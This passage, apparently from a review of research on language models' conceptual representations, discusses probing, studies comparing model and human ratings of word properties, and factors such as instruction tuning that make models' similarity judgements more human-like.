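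None of these experiments shows that a model uses the distinctions a probe can recover from its activations to generate text. A probe can detect information that later layers don't use. To show that the model uses a distinction, researchers would have to alter the relevant direction in the activations and see whether the text changes.

### Ratings when asked, and properties left unsaid

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a similar difference between what models can recover and what they produce unprompted. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and social content. The best model's ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.76 on average, compared with an estimated ceiling of about 0.89 based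 on how well people agree with each other. Larger models generally came closer to this ceiling.

In another experiment, the models listed four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory and motor experience, feelings and other internal states, social content, and verbal association. For each word, they compared how often each kind appeared in the models' answers and in people's. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, against an estimated ceiling of 0.97, and larger models were not reliably better. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. Their answers also resembled each other's much more than they resembled people's.

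The experiments used different words, and neither included questions about typicality. Still, they show that models that seldom mention emotional properties unprompted can rate a word's emotional content fairly well, so it is hard to infer what a model lacks from what it leaves out. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features in Gemma models that tracked some of the human dimensions. Strengthening these features made the models produce more properties of the corresponding kind, which is direct evidence that the information can influence their output.

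### What makes a model's similarities human-like

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found evidence against the idea that looser clusters make a model more human-like, which one might expect if excessive compression separated models from people. They gave 77 open models 35,000 questions each about 128 everyday objects, asking which of two objects was more similar to a third. They built a 30-dimensional map from each model's answers and compared it with a map based on 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, who had picked the odd one out of three objects.

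Instruction tuning was the best predictor of agreement with people, even after adjusting for model size, training data and other features. It also appeared to pull members of the same category together and push different categories apart, so tighter clusters were associated with more human-like similarities. Wider layers helped too, but the number of parameters made no significant difference after adjusting for the other features.

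Models' agreement with people had a correlation of 0.71 with their MMLU scores, but there was no clear relationship for L. The tasks partly explain this difference. Similarity questions and benchmarks both require a model to follow instructions, so a model that misunderstands questions will do badly on both. The maps also come from answers rather than activations, so a model could come to agree more with people by making better use of distinctions it already had.

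However, general ability is not sufficient for close agreement with people. GPT-5.4 agreed with them less well than some open models with much lower benchmark scores. FastText, which produces fixed word vectors much as word2vec does, did notably well despite being far smaller than any of the language models. Simple word vectors thus did well in two very different comparisons, one with typicality ratings and one with similarity judgements.

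Models' categories agreed better with human ones for concrete objects and typical category members, and worse for words with several meanings. A benchmark made up mostly of typical items, such as robins and chairs, would therefore show higher agreement than one with many atypical items, such as penguins and footstools. The results for individual training choices are correlational, since instruction-tuned models differ from others in many ways. In the few model families with public checkpoints from successive training stages, agreement rose after training on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers had less effect.
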